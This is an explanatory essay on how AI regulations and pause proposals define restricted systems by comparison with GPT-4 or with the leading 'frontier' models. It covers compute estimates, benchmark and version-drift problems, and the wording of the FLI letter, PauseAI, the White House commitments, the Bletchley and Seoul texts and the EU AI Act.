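# Defining restricted AI systems by comparison with a named model or the leading models

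## What it means to define a restricted system by comparison

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* asked all AI laboratories to pause "the training of AI systems more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. The American company OpenAI had released GPT-4, a language model, earlier that month. More than 31,000 people went on to sign the letter. The quoted phrase is a comparative definition, which means it identifies the systems to restrict by comparing them with another AI system, whereas a speed limit sets a number. Governments, lawmakers and AI companies have since written many more such definitions, often using the word "frontier".

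Suppose a laboratory in April 2023 had planned a large training run and wanted to comply with the letter. Its managers would need to know whether "powerful" referred to a model's size, the computation used to train it, its exam results or something else, and they would need GPT-4's figure on the same measure. They would also need to know whether a model slightly better than GPT-4 counted, and whether "GPT-4" meant the March 2023 version or whatever OpenAI later sold under that name. Somebody would have to settle disagreements, but the signatories named no judge, although they wanted the pause to be "public and verifiable". Because the letter was about training, the managers would have to compare GPT-4 with a model that did not exist yet.

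### Models, systems and training

The letter's phrase conflates models with systems, which are different things. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, reviewed 896 academic papers and more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents and found confusion between the two terms. They propose that a model consists of its trained parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and its architecture (the arrangement of the calculations that use those numbers). A system, in their proposal, is a model plus other components, including an interface through which people or programs reach it. Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, give GPT-5 as an example of a model and ChatGPT as an example of a system, because ChatGPT combines several models with a chat window, web access and other software.

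GPT-4 is a model, but the letter asked for a pause on "systems". The difference matters because software added to a model can improve its performance. A model that can search the web, keep notes and run code will finish tasks that the same model fails in a chat window without those tools. Anyone who compares two models therefore has to give them comparable harnesses. A harness is the software that supplies a model's tools, memory and instructions during a test.

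Developers first pretrain a model on billions or trillions of examples of text, images and other material. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and produces a base model with broad knowledge. They then refine the model in post-training, for instance by training it further on chosen examples or by reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used in these stages, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP).

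For years, more training compute was the main route to a better model. Bengio and colleagues report that since January 2025 the gains have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) observes that pretraining compute was an early test of which models fell under frontier rules, and that reinforcement learning and computation at the time of use have since grown in relative importance. This complicates any rule that relies on compute, because two models with the same pretraining compute can now differ greatly in what they can do.

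The other common way to compare models is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks on which testers score each model. Benchmarks measure performance directly, but no single one covers everything a general-purpose model does. Bengio and colleagues call the capabilities of current systems "jagged" because a system can do very well on a hard benchmark and still fail at some basic task. This makes a single measure of capability difficult to defend.

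### The general form and its five choices

With these terms, most comparative definitions fit one form. A rule restricts a system $x$ at time $t$ if

$$m(x) > m(b(t)) + \delta$$

where $m$ is some measure of power, $b(t)$ is the comparator (the model, or group of models, that the rule uses as its reference at time $t$) and $\delta$ is the margin. With $\delta = 0$, any system that beats the comparator falls under the rule. A positive margin leaves room for small improvements, and a negative one reaches systems that are somewhat behind. For quantities that grow by multiples, as training compute does, a ratio makes more sense: the rule restricts $x$ if $m(x) > k \cdot m(b(t))$, so that $k = 2$ catches anything with more than twice the comparator's compute.

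The formula does not specify the measure, the comparator, the margin, the date or who decides. If the drafter leaves any of these out, whoever applies the rule will have to settle it.

The measure has to rank systems, and some candidate measures can't. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) describes a model A that beats a model B on compute and dataset size, while B uses a more efficient algorithm or better data. Taken together, these features do not settle which model is ahead. A single combined score always does, but only because somebody has decided how much each feature counts. A rule with a margin also needs a scale on which distances are meaningful, because a ranking doesn't show how far ahead the leader is.

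A comparator can be one model or a group, and a group needs a rule for turning many scores into one, such as taking the best score or an average. An early definition quoted by Anderljung and colleagues referred to "the average capabilities of the most capable existing models", which leaves open how many models to average. It is also hard to decide which models belong in the group, because companies use some models internally before releasing them, or never release them. Bengio and colleagues point out that outsiders know especially little about these models, so if they count, a rival may be unable to find out what the comparator is.

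Small differences in wording change the scope a good deal. If a rule covers any model "more powerful than" the best existing model, it covers no existing model, since the best one can't be more powerful than itself. A new model that surpasses the best one is covered, but only until it becomes the best existing model. If the rule instead covers models that "match or exceed" the best existing model, the leading model is always covered.

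The margin addresses a problem common to all thresholds. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) says that most risks vary continuously while a threshold sets a discrete boundary, so two nearly identical systems can land on opposite sides. A comparison adds measurement error from two sources, since someone has to score both the comparator and the new system. If repeated tests of one model differ by two points, then without a margin, chance decides whether a system that scores close to the comparator is restricted.

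The date determines which comparator applies. A drafter sets a fixed baseline once, by name or by date, while a moving baseline changes whenever a better model appears. SB 1047, a Californian bill, shows why a drafter might write a year into the text. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, reproduces the version that the state senate passed in May 2024, before later amendments and the governor's veto. That version covered models trained with more than $10^{26}$ FLOP, and also models that "could reasonably be expected" to perform as well as one trained with that much compute "in 2024". Algorithms improve, so the same amount of compute produces a more capable model each year, and without the year the baseline would have risen along with the models the bill was meant to cover.

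The words "could reasonably be expected" address a second timing question, which is when to measure the new system. Developers can estimate a training run's compute in advance because they plan and pay for it, but they can generally measure a model's capabilities only once it exists. So a rule that restricts training by capability has to replace $m(x)$ with a forecast, which the developer is usually best placed to make.

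Regulators can decide which models a definition covers, though courts may make the final decision. The European Union's AI Act lets the European Commission designate a model as posing systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. In the United States, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which his successor revoked, directed the Department of Commerce to set and update the technical conditions for the order's reporting rules. Since the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Loper Bright*, American judges no longer have to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous federal statute. If Congress passed a definition like the SB 1047 draft without saying which agency may work out the equivalent compute for a later year, a developer could challenge the agency's figure in court, as *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* warns.

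### Named models, leading models and absolute thresholds

Definitions of restricted systems come in three kinds, according to what stands on the right-hand side of the formula.

A named-model definition has one identified model as its comparator. "More powerful than GPT-4" is the standard example.

A frontier-relative definition compares a system with whichever models are the most capable at the relevant time. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) uses one such definition, from that year's AI summit in Seoul. It covers general-purpose systems that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models".

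An absolute threshold is a constant that does not depend on any other model. Under the AI Act, for example, a general-purpose model trained with more than $10^{25}$ FLOP counts as having "high impact capabilities" unless its developer shows otherwise.

A definition that compares systems with a named model is similar to one that states a fixed threshold. GPT-4 has a definite training compute and a definite score on any given benchmark, so "more powerful than GPT-4" also sets a fixed threshold once someone has chosen a measure and applied it to one version of the model. But the drafters have not written that number down, so someone has to find it out, and the people who know it best work for the company that made the model. A frontier-relative definition has no fixed threshold, so whoever applies it has to work out the current one each time.

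The SB 1047 draft falls between these kinds of definition. It compared systems with a model described by compute and year, whether or not such a model existed. According to the figures in *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, the most capable models of the time had used $5 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP or less. A developer would have had to compare its planned model with one that nobody could test.

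Some absolute thresholds are also based on comparison. According to the same paper, American drafters chose $10^{26}$ partly because a model above that line would be a clear step beyond anything then in use. The text contains only the number, so the threshold stays the same as the leading models advance.

The word "frontier" is a poor guide to whether a text defines systems by comparison, so it is safer to look for the comparator itself. In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), it means capability relative to contemporaries, as opposed to generality, which is the range of tasks a model performs. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) also defines frontier AI by capability, with no fixed amount of compute and a boundary that shifts as the technology advances. California's SB 53, a law of 2025, sets an absolute threshold, using "frontier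 model" for a foundation model (one trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks) above $10^{26}$ operations. Anderljung and colleagues use the word for highly capable foundation models that could be dangerous enough to threaten public safety, regardless of how they rank against other models. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) surveys the competing definitions and concludes that there is still no agreed one.

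### Why compare at all

Regulators in some industries can set explicit limits on risk. Koessler and colleagues cite American aviation, where the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators treat a risk of death to a member of the public above one in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable. Nobody can confidently apply such a limit to AI, because estimates of the risk from a given model are still highly unreliable. Koessler and colleagues therefore advise companies to rely mainly on capability thresholds, which name abilities a model must not have without extra safeguards, and to use compute only as a first filter.

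A capability threshold still requires knowing which level of ability is dangerous. Anderljung and colleagues offered examples, such as enabling a non-expert to make a new biological weapon, but conceded that it was unclear where to set the threshold. They also knew of no rigorous way to tell before training whether a planned model would cross it. They advised assuming that the next generation of leading models might cross it.

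A model already in use is a more concrete reference point, and the comparison is easy to understand. A legislator who has spent an afternoon with GPT-4 has some idea of what "more powerful than GPT-4" would mean, and probably none of what $10^{25}$ operations amount to. Anderljung and colleagues write that a good legal definition should be, among other things, understandable and precise. The letter's phrase is understandable but imprecise, which is tolerable in a public appeal but much less so in a statute that imposes fines.

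Anderljung and colleagues also set out a safety argument for comparison, as one option for regulators. Any model expected to perform worse than the most capable models that testers have shown to lack dangerous abilities should lack them too, so regulators need only look at models that perform better. This assumes that the comparator is safe and that danger rises with the measure used to compare models. The signatories did not claim that GPT-4 was safe in March 2023. Anderljung and colleagues doubt that the second assumption holds reliably, because a change of algorithm or data might make a model risky even when it appears weaker, and the information needed to tell a trivial change from a risky one may be secret or hard to interpret.

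The letter's signatories instead objected to a "dangerous race to ever-larger unpredictable black-box models", and GPT-4 marked how far that race had gone. Their argument assumes only that people know less about the next model than about the last one. This is a much weaker assumption than that the last one is safe, and it was easy to accept in the spring of 2023.

The phrase "more powerful than GPT-4" is compatible with three reasons for choosing a comparator, and each calls for a different rule about when to replace it. If the comparator was chosen because it passed safety tests, a stronger model should replace it once that model has passed them too, not merely when it is released. If it was chosen to stop a race, it should stay the same until the reason for stopping the race no longer applies. If the concern is that newer models are unfamiliar, they can replace it as people gain experience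 with them, whether or not anyone has shown them to be safe.

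## Limits set by a named model: "more powerful than GPT-4"

The best-known definition based on a named model is still the one in the 2023 letter from the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on large-scale risks from technology. The letter asked for a pause by "all key actors" and, if they could not arrange one quickly, a government moratorium. It did not explain what "more powerful than GPT-4" meant or, as Fortune (2023) pointed out, how anyone would verify the pause.

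The Future of Life Institute tried to fill that gap on 31 March 2023 with its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause*, which described the request as a pause on training "models larger than GPT-4". In response to the complaint that nobody knew what "more powerful than GPT-4" meant, the institute said that most researchers regarded the total computation in a training run as "a good proxy for how powerful it is". A pause could therefore apply to runs "exceeding some threshold", though the institute gave no number for it.

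### Three limits in one phrase

"More powerful", "larger" and "above some threshold" are three different limits, and real models fall under one and escape another.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps a database of AI models, estimates that GPT-4's training used $2.1 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants a halt to advanced AI development, gives lower estimates for two newer models in *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*. It puts the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 at about $4 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B at about $5 \times 10^{24}$, roughly a fifth and a quarter of GPT-4's compute. gpt-oss-120B also has only about 120 billion parameters, while outsiders' guesses for GPT-4 started above a trillion. Yet both models date from 2025, MIRI calls them near-frontier,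 and both are more capable than GPT-4 was. A pause on systems more powerful than GPT-4 would have stopped their training, but a pause on larger models or larger training runs would have allowed gpt-oss-120B.

A larger model can also be less powerful. Google's Switch Transformer had 1.6 trillion parameters, but Google trained it on as little as 200 billion tokens (pieces of text), according to *Fundamentals of Generative Large Language Models and Perspectives in Cyber-Defense* (2023). Switch Transformer was larger than GPT-4 if the lower guesses at GPT-4's size are right, but it was not more powerful. In OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), GPT-4 scores 86.4% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, and the best language model from any other developer scores 70.7%.

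A compute threshold need not match GPT-4's level. If the institute had picked $10^{25}$ FLOP, the figure now in the EU's AI Act, its pause would have covered Nvidia's Nemotron-4 340B, at $1.8 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, and Mistral Large, from the French company Mistral, at $1.1 \times 10^{25}$. Epoch AI estimates that both used less compute than GPT-4.

The FAQ doesn't establish which limit the signatories wanted. Institute staff wrote the letter in consultation with a few experts, and the other signatories first saw it when the institute asked them to sign. The institute also warned that the FAQ did not necessarily reflect the signatories' views. The thousands of people who endorsed the phrase could have read it in different ways.

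### PauseAI's definition

PauseAI, a campaign group, took up the same phrase and defined it. In the October 2024 version of its proposal, PauseAI (2024) counts a model $x$ as more powerful than GPT-4 if

$$N(x) > 10^{12} \quad \text{or} \quad C(x) > 10^{25} \quad \text{or} \quad \hat{m}(x) > m(\text{GPT-4})$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters, $C$ is training compute in FLOP and $\hat{m}$ is the capability that people expect the model to have. Any one condition is enough. That closes some escape routes, because a developer who builds a small model with clever methods still meets the capability condition, and one who disputes the capability forecast still has to stay under the compute limit.

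But the definition is too broad to be a comparison with GPT-4. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 used about twice the permitted compute, so the definition counts GPT-4 as more powerful than itself. It also includes Switch Transformer on size alone. The capability condition repeats the phrase that PauseAI set out to define, so it doesn't settle what it means to "exceed GPT-4".

PauseAI says it uses the three conditions instead of defining "narrow" AI because developers would have strong incentives to stretch the word. But size and compute don't measure breadth, so limits on them can cover specialised systems that it would be strange to call more powerful than GPT-4. Epoch AI, for example, thinks the video generators Sora, Veo 2 and Veo 3 probably took more than $10^{25}$ FLOP to train, though it labels these judgements speculative.

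Four months later, PauseAI (2025) kept the limits on parameters and compute but dropped the comparison with GPT-4 and used an expected score above 86% on MMLU instead. That is almost exactly the 86.4% OpenAI had reported for GPT-4, so the model still seems to set the threshold. The new headline asks for a pause on "the most powerful general AI systems", which suggests a limit that rises as models improve, but the definition under it uses only fixed thresholds.

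| Text | What it restricts | Measure | Must someone know GPT-4's figure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter, March 2023 | Systems "more powerful than GPT-4" | None stated | Yes |
| FAQ, March 2023 | Models "larger than GPT-4" | Size, presumably parameters | Yes |
| FAQ, March 2023 | Training runs above "some threshold" | Training compute, no number | Only to set the threshold |
| PauseAI, October 2024 | Models that meet any of three conditions | Parameters, compute or expected capability | For the capability condition |
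| PauseAI, February 2025 | Models that meet any of three conditions | Parameters, compute or expected MMLU score | No |

### The argument for a named ceiling

Read together, the letter and the FAQ contain an argument for setting the limit at GPT-4. People understand at once what the limit refers to, they can support it without agreeing on how much capability is dangerous, and it binds only a few developers. Such a proposal can gather support quickly, which matters to anyone who thinks a pause should start immediately.

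The first premise is that people understand the ceiling at once. One objection is that they recognize the name without understanding the limit, as the institute's own FAQ shows. A defender can reply that this hardly mattered in the spring of 2023, because almost no other model was close to GPT-4. On MMLU, GPT-4 led the next language model by nearly 16 points and the best system tuned for that exam by 11. With a gap that wide, most measures would have given the same result for most existing models. The phrase was therefore unclear mainly for the models that laboratories were about to train, which were the ones it was meant to restrict.

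The next premise is that nobody has to agree on a level of danger. Someone can object that every ceiling implies a view about danger, since otherwise GPT-3.5 or a model twice as good as GPT-4 would serve equally well. MIRI's proposal shows that a ceiling can be only loosely tied to such a view. To leave a buffer, MIRI sets its main limit well below the leading models of the day, although it believes that those models "aren't yet dangerous in the relevant sense". The letter's signatories could likewise say that they chose the point where their knowledge ran out.

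That reply is enough to justify starting a pause, but it doesn't settle when to end one. The signatories wanted developers to build powerful systems only once "their effects will be positive and their risks will be manageable", and they wanted safety protocols that would make systems safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". Anyone who applies those tests has to decide what counts as dangerous. Because the signatories asked for a six-month pause, they could put off that question until the autumn. PauseAI's pause lasts "until we know how to build them safely", so whether it ever ends depends on the answer.

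The institute wrote that its call addressed "a very small pool of actors". This was true in 2023, and it made the pause look feasible, because a handful of companies could in principle agree to it. The objection is that the number of developers bound by the ceiling grows. Epoch AI concludes that a rule based on a compute threshold must either cope with a large number of qualifying models or raise the threshold over time. A supporter of the letter can answer that six months is too short for much growth. PauseAI can't give that answer, and it acknowledges that training costs are falling so fast that a potentially superintelligent model may one day cost a few thousand dollars. It therefore suggests that governments consider restricting the publication of training algorithms and limiting improvements in computer hardware, which would affect far more people than those at a few AI companies.

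The argument is reasonably strong for a short pause in 2023, but it weakens the longer the limit stays in place.

### Letting followers catch up

A limit set at the level of the leading model favors the leader's competitors, because it stops the leader while everyone below that level can keep training. If a rival needs $T$ months to match GPT-4, the pause lasts $P$ months, and the leader makes no progress in the meantime, the leader's lead shrinks from $T$ months to $T - P$, or to nothing if $P$ is longer than $T$.

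In response to a version of this objection about other countries, the Future of Life Institute said that six months "is not long enough for others to 'catch-up'" and that nobody wins by building super-powerful AI that they can't predict or control.

Events roughly support the claim about timing. The first models from OpenAI's rivals on Epoch AI's list were Inflection-2 and Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra. The start-up Inflection announced Inflection-2 in November 2023, with about half of GPT-4's compute, and Gemini 1.0 Ultra followed in December with more than twice GPT-4's compute. That puts $T$ at about eight months from the date of the letter. A six-month pause would not have let these rivals catch up, but OpenAI would have lost most of its lead, which would have shrunk from about eight months to two.

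The claim that nobody wins does not answer the objection, because it is about systems more powerful than GPT-4. The pause still allowed developers trailing OpenAI to train systems up to GPT-4's level, and they would gain from reaching that level, where OpenAI already had paying customers.

Critics of the ceiling tend to leave out that it also stops the follower at GPT-4's level. If everyone complies, a long pause ends in a tie and nobody overtakes the leader. A tie may not be good for safety, though, because several companies at the same level may race harder once the pause ends, while a company with a comfortable lead can slow down without losing it.

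PauseAI, which wants an open-ended pause, accepts most of the objection. It says countries and companies will not risk their competitive advantage with a long pause unless others pause too, so it proposes a treaty for all members of the United Nations. It later added that the United States and China must be involved and that no single country should be able to veto the treaty. It also lists ending up with less safety-minded organisations as one way a pause could fail.

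Critics of the letter had a particular follower in mind, Elon Musk, who signed it. The Future of Life Institute's May 2023 PDF of the letter lists him as chief executive of SpaceX, Tesla and Twitter. According to the NZ Herald, Nevada secretary of state records show that X.AI Corp was formed on 9 March 2023 with Musk as its director. Dawn's *Elon Musk forms artificial intelligence company* places this "several weeks" before he signed. That may slightly overstate the gap, since 9 March is 13 days before the date on the letter and 20 days before 29 March, when Yoshua Bengio co-signed it according to Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*. Dawn also repeats an Insider report that Musk had bought thousands of processors and hired engineers for an AI project at Twitter. OpenAI, which was in litigation with Musk when it published its own timeline, also dates the start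 of xAI to March 2023.

The dates show that Musk had founded a competitor before he signed, but not why he signed, and he had expressed worries about AI for years. He was one of thousands of signatories and did not help write the letter, and his signature makes its argument no better or worse. Still, the episode shows why the level of a ceiling matters to the people who propose it. A ceiling at GPT-4 did not restrict a company with no model for as long as it stayed behind. Epoch AI's 2025 list put xAI's Grok-3 at $4.6 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP, about 22 times its estimate for GPT-4 and the largest figure on the list.

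### GPT-4 as a comparator

Enforcing the letter would have required facts about GPT-4, and OpenAI kept the most useful ones secret. It withheld the model's size, hardware, training compute, data and training method, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications".

Outsiders therefore had to guess GPT-4's size. *Fundamentals of Generative Large Language Models and Perspectives in Cyber-Defense* estimated it from a performance curve that OpenAI had published. If GPT-4 followed the scaling laws known for ordinary models, it had around 17 trillion parameters and would have needed about 28 trillion tokens of text, some 60 times what was available for GPT-3. The paper considered a mixture-of-experts design more realistic. In such a model, only some of the parameters work on each token, and on that assumption the underlying model had about 1.1 trillion parameters. The two estimates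 differ by a factor of about 15, so a regulator who wanted to ban models larger than GPT-4 could not have specified the size.

Compute is easier to estimate. ORCG's *Operationalising the definition of highly capable AI* describes two methods. One counts the operations in each pass through the network and multiplies by the number of passes, which requires details of the architecture that a developer may refuse to reveal. The other works from the hardware:

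$$C = (\text{number of chips}) \times (\text{peak FLOP per second}) \times (\text{utilisation}) \times (\text{training time in seconds})$$

Utilisation is the share of the chips' maximum speed that the training run achieves, usually 30% to 40%. Epoch AI based its figure for GPT-4 on hardware and training time, and marks the figure as low-precision.

For many rival models, Epoch AI has neither kind of information, so it infers compute from benchmark scores. When it tested this method on models with known compute, the estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. Its estimate by this method for GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, is $3.8 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP. If that is too high by a factor of 2.2, the true figure is $1.7 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, which is below GPT-4's, so an average error is enough to put GPT-4o on the wrong side of the limit.

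Even OpenAI's competitors stated their compute relative to GPT-4's. Inflection claimed that Inflection-2.5 used 40% of GPT-4's compute, although OpenAI had never published that figure. 40% of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4 is $8.4 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, less than the $10^{25}$ FLOP that Inflection had reported for the model's weaker predecessor. Epoch AI assumed that Inflection-2.5 had used at least as much compute as its predecessor, so it recorded $10^{25}$ FLOP for the newer model.

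OpenAI published GPT-4's test results, which helps with a capability comparison, but the results came from different versions of the model. OpenAI's report gave separate exam results for GPT-4 with and without the ability to process images. Image input raised the score on one American school mathematics contest, the AMC 12, from 48 to 60 points out of 150, and lowered it on another, the AMC 10, from 36 to 30. The exam results came from the post-trained model, while the MMLU result came from the base model, before post-training. PauseAI's 86% line therefore matches the score of a version that OpenAI did not offer to the public.

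In June 2023 OpenAI announced that programs using the plain name "gpt-4" would switch automatically to a new version on 27 June, about three months after the letter and within the six-month pause it asked for. Users who wanted the March version had to request it as "gpt-4-0314".

Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, gave the March and June versions the same tasks. Accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1% on 1,000 questions about whether a number was prime. It fell from 83.6% to 35.2% on 500 questions that involved counting "happy numbers", which are whole numbers defined by a repeated calculation on their digits. The June version did better on questions that required combining several facts.

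Most of the drop in accuracy on prime numbers came from a change in style. The prompt included an instruction to reason step by step. The March version did so, averaging 638 characters per response, while the June version usually gave only an answer, nearly always "not prime". Half the numbers were prime, so always answering "not prime" would score about 50%. When Chen and colleagues left out the instruction to reason, the March version scored 59.6% and the June version 51.0%, a gap of about 9 points instead of 33. The June version had therefore not necessarily lost the ability, but anyone who gave both versions the same step-by-step prompt would have recorded a large drop.

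GPT-3.5, OpenAI's older and weaker model, improved from 49.6% to 76.2% on the prime-number test between March and June 2023. By that test, it was more powerful than GPT-4 in June but not in March. A sensible judge would use more than one test, but the case shows that the answer can depend on which version of GPT-4 is the comparator. It also raises the awkward compliance question of whether OpenAI trained a system more powerful than GPT-4 when it produced a version that was better at combining facts.

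This difference is too large to be explained by chance. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models (2026)* cites a later edition of the same study, in which a single version gave different answers to repeated questions 2.8% and 7.0% of the time. It also cites a 2026 test of ChatGPT-5 by Kirgis and colleagues, who used the same model name two months apart and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. A drafter who wants a fixed baseline must therefore name a dated version, because the company can change which model a product name refers to.

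Naming a dated version has its own weakness, because the company can withdraw it. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations* page, which lists retired models, OpenAI shut down gpt-4-0314 on 26 March 2026, almost exactly three years after the letter. It scheduled the June 2023 version and the plain name "gpt-4" for shutdown on 23 October 2026. By November OpenAI no longer listed either among its upcoming shutdowns, which suggests that the shutdown went ahead. Microsoft, which offered GPT-4 through its own cloud service, had set 6 June 2025 as the retirement date for gpt-4-0314 there.

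After shutdown, a model no longer accepts requests through OpenAI's standard interface for programmers. OpenAI offers some customers dedicated capacity for continued access to retired models, so a regulator might be able to negotiate or compel access. Other people can't run GPT-4 themselves because OpenAI never released its parameters. Old scores remain, but a benchmark designed in 2027 will have no GPT-4 result to compare with unless OpenAI, one of the companies the limit would restrict, cooperates.

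### Predicting power before training

Anyone who applied the letter would have needed to forecast what a planned model could do, even if they had GPT-4's exact scores and a working copy of it. PauseAI's phrase "expected to exceed" makes the need for a forecast explicit, which the letter's wording does not.

Some forecasts are good, and GPT-4 is the best-documented example. OpenAI trained small models with the same methods and fitted this curve to their results:

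$$L(C) = aC^{b} + c$$

$L$ is the model's loss, its average error in predicting the next piece of text. $C$ is training compute, $c$ is the part of the loss that no amount of compute removes, and $a$ and $b$ are fitted constants, with $b$ negative so that loss falls as compute grows. The curve, fitted to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss. OpenAI also used models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute to forecast how often GPT-4 would solve problems from HumanEval, a set of programming tasks. It set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The forecasts were accurate for most groups, though GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest group.

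One might turn the curve into a rule. If $L_0$ is GPT-4's loss on some agreed text, a planned model will have a lower loss when

$$C > \left(\frac{L_0 - c}{a}\right)^{1/b}$$

so the ceiling becomes an amount of compute that a developer can calculate before training. Unfortunately each developer has its own $a$, $b$ and $c$, which depend on its data and methods. A company with better methods reaches GPT-4's loss with less compute, and only that company has the small models from which to work out how much less. It would also need $L_0$. OpenAI measured the loss on its own internal code, which outsiders don't have. Finally, it made the loss forecast shortly after GPT-4's training had begun, which would be too late for a rule that forbids starting.

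A low loss is also not quite what people mean by power. OpenAI conceded that "certain capabilities remain hard to predict" and gave the example of Hindsight Neglect, a task on which its models had got worse as they grew. GPT-4 reversed the trend, so extrapolating from the smaller models would have wrongly predicted a further decline.

The FAQ's fallback, a limit on training compute, is practical because it needs no such forecast. Training compute was a fair proxy for capability in 2023, but it has since both overstated and understated it. GPT-4.5 used about three times as much compute as GPT-4 by Epoch AI's estimate, yet Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* recalls that many people found it disappointing. Epoch AI judges that OpenAI's later GPT-4.1 performs better than GPT-4.5. Tan, in a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that PauseAI's approach predates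 the shift towards computation at the time of use. Developers can add this computation after training, when a limit on training no longer applies.

A regulator could avoid the forecast by letting training start, testing the unfinished model at intervals, and ordering the company to stop once the model matches GPT-4. PauseAI's demand for "oversight during training runs" would allow this. Inspectors would need access to the laboratory, however, and their tests would miss any capability that post-training and added software contributed later. A company could also spend most of the money for a model before being ordered to stop, which would give it a strong reason to dispute the test.

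### What happened

Laboratories continued to train larger models without a pause, and no government imposed the moratorium that the signatories had requested as a fallback. By June 2025, developers had trained over 30 models "at the scale of GPT-4", according to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*.

That count includes models estimated to have used less training compute than GPT-4, because Epoch AI drew its line at $10^{25}$ FLOP, about half of its estimate for GPT-4. It listed 33 models, including GPT-4, and gave compute figures for 25. Of the 24 other than GPT-4, 14 have estimates above GPT-4's, one is level with it (Mistral Large 2) and nine are below. Epoch AI was confident that the remaining eight, which include OpenAI's o1 and o3, were above $10^{25}$ FLOP, but not confident enough to give figures for them. It named 22 more models that it thought were probably under the line but could not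 rule out.

The 33 models came from 12 companies, including Saudi Aramco, Huawei and ByteDance, so the "very small pool of actors" of March 2023 had grown considerably in just over two years. The list also leaves out models like DeepSeek-R1, which surpassed GPT-4 using far less compute.

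## Limits set by the leading models: definitions of "frontier"

In July 2023, four months after the letter, seven AI companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made promises to the White House that relied on almost the same comparison. Ee and O'Brien, in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, considered the announcement notable because it explicitly targeted frontier models.

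Where a commitment mentions particular models, it applies only to generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". Digital Watch's *Voluntary commitments from leading artificial intelligence companies to manage the risks* gives the example of models more powerful than "any currently released models". Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023) lists all the named examples: OpenAI's GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 2, Google's PaLM 2, Amazon's Titan and, for image generation, OpenAI's DALL-E 2.

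Only the strongest of the four language models on that list affects the result, because any model more powerful than that one is also more powerful than the other three. The American think tank CNAS (2023) called GPT-4 the best general-purpose system of the day, so for language models the clause initially meant "more powerful than GPT-4", as the letter had. But the drafters had also written "current", which left open whether GPT-4 would remain the comparator.

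Later definitions compare systems with the leading models without naming any. Governments used this approach in *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), agreed at the first AI safety summit, in England. Companies followed in *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), whose definition the Montreal AI Ethics Institute quotes. The UK government published both documents. The EU used similar words in its AI Act. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, and *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal for outside inspection of AI companies, both allow for a one-year lag in the comparison.

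| Text | Words of comparison | Frontier of which date? | Compared with | Do unreleased models count as comparators? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, July 2023 | "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier" | "Current": July 2023 or the present | Every released model | No |
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models" | "Today": November 2023 or the present | A group | Not stated |
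| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models" | Not stated | A group | Not stated |
| EU AI Act, Article 3(64) | "match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose AI models" | Not stated | A group | Not stated |
| Frontier Model Forum | Outperforms "all other models that have been widely deployed for at least 12 months" | One year before the present | Every model deployed for that long | No |
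| *Frontier AI Auditing*, January 2026 | "no more than a year behind the state-of-the-art" | One year before the present | The state of the art | Not stated |

### "Exceed" or "match or exceed"

The White House commitments cover only models that exceed the frontier. As CNAS pointed out at the time, they did not apply to systems only as capable as GPT-4, which left out companies that were catching up with OpenAI. Inflection had signed the commitments, but the model-specific commitments did not cover Inflection-2, which it announced that November, unless the model was more powerful overall than GPT-4. The Bletchley, Seoul and EU definitions would include a model that matched the leading ones.

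The word "exceed" works better for duties that apply before a model's release than for those that continue after it. The companies promised internal and external security testing before release, when a new leading model still exceeds every released model, so that promise applies. They also promised transparency reports on what their systems can and can't do. That duty would lapse once the model was released and became part of the frontier, unless the company had classified the model beforehand and kept to that classification.

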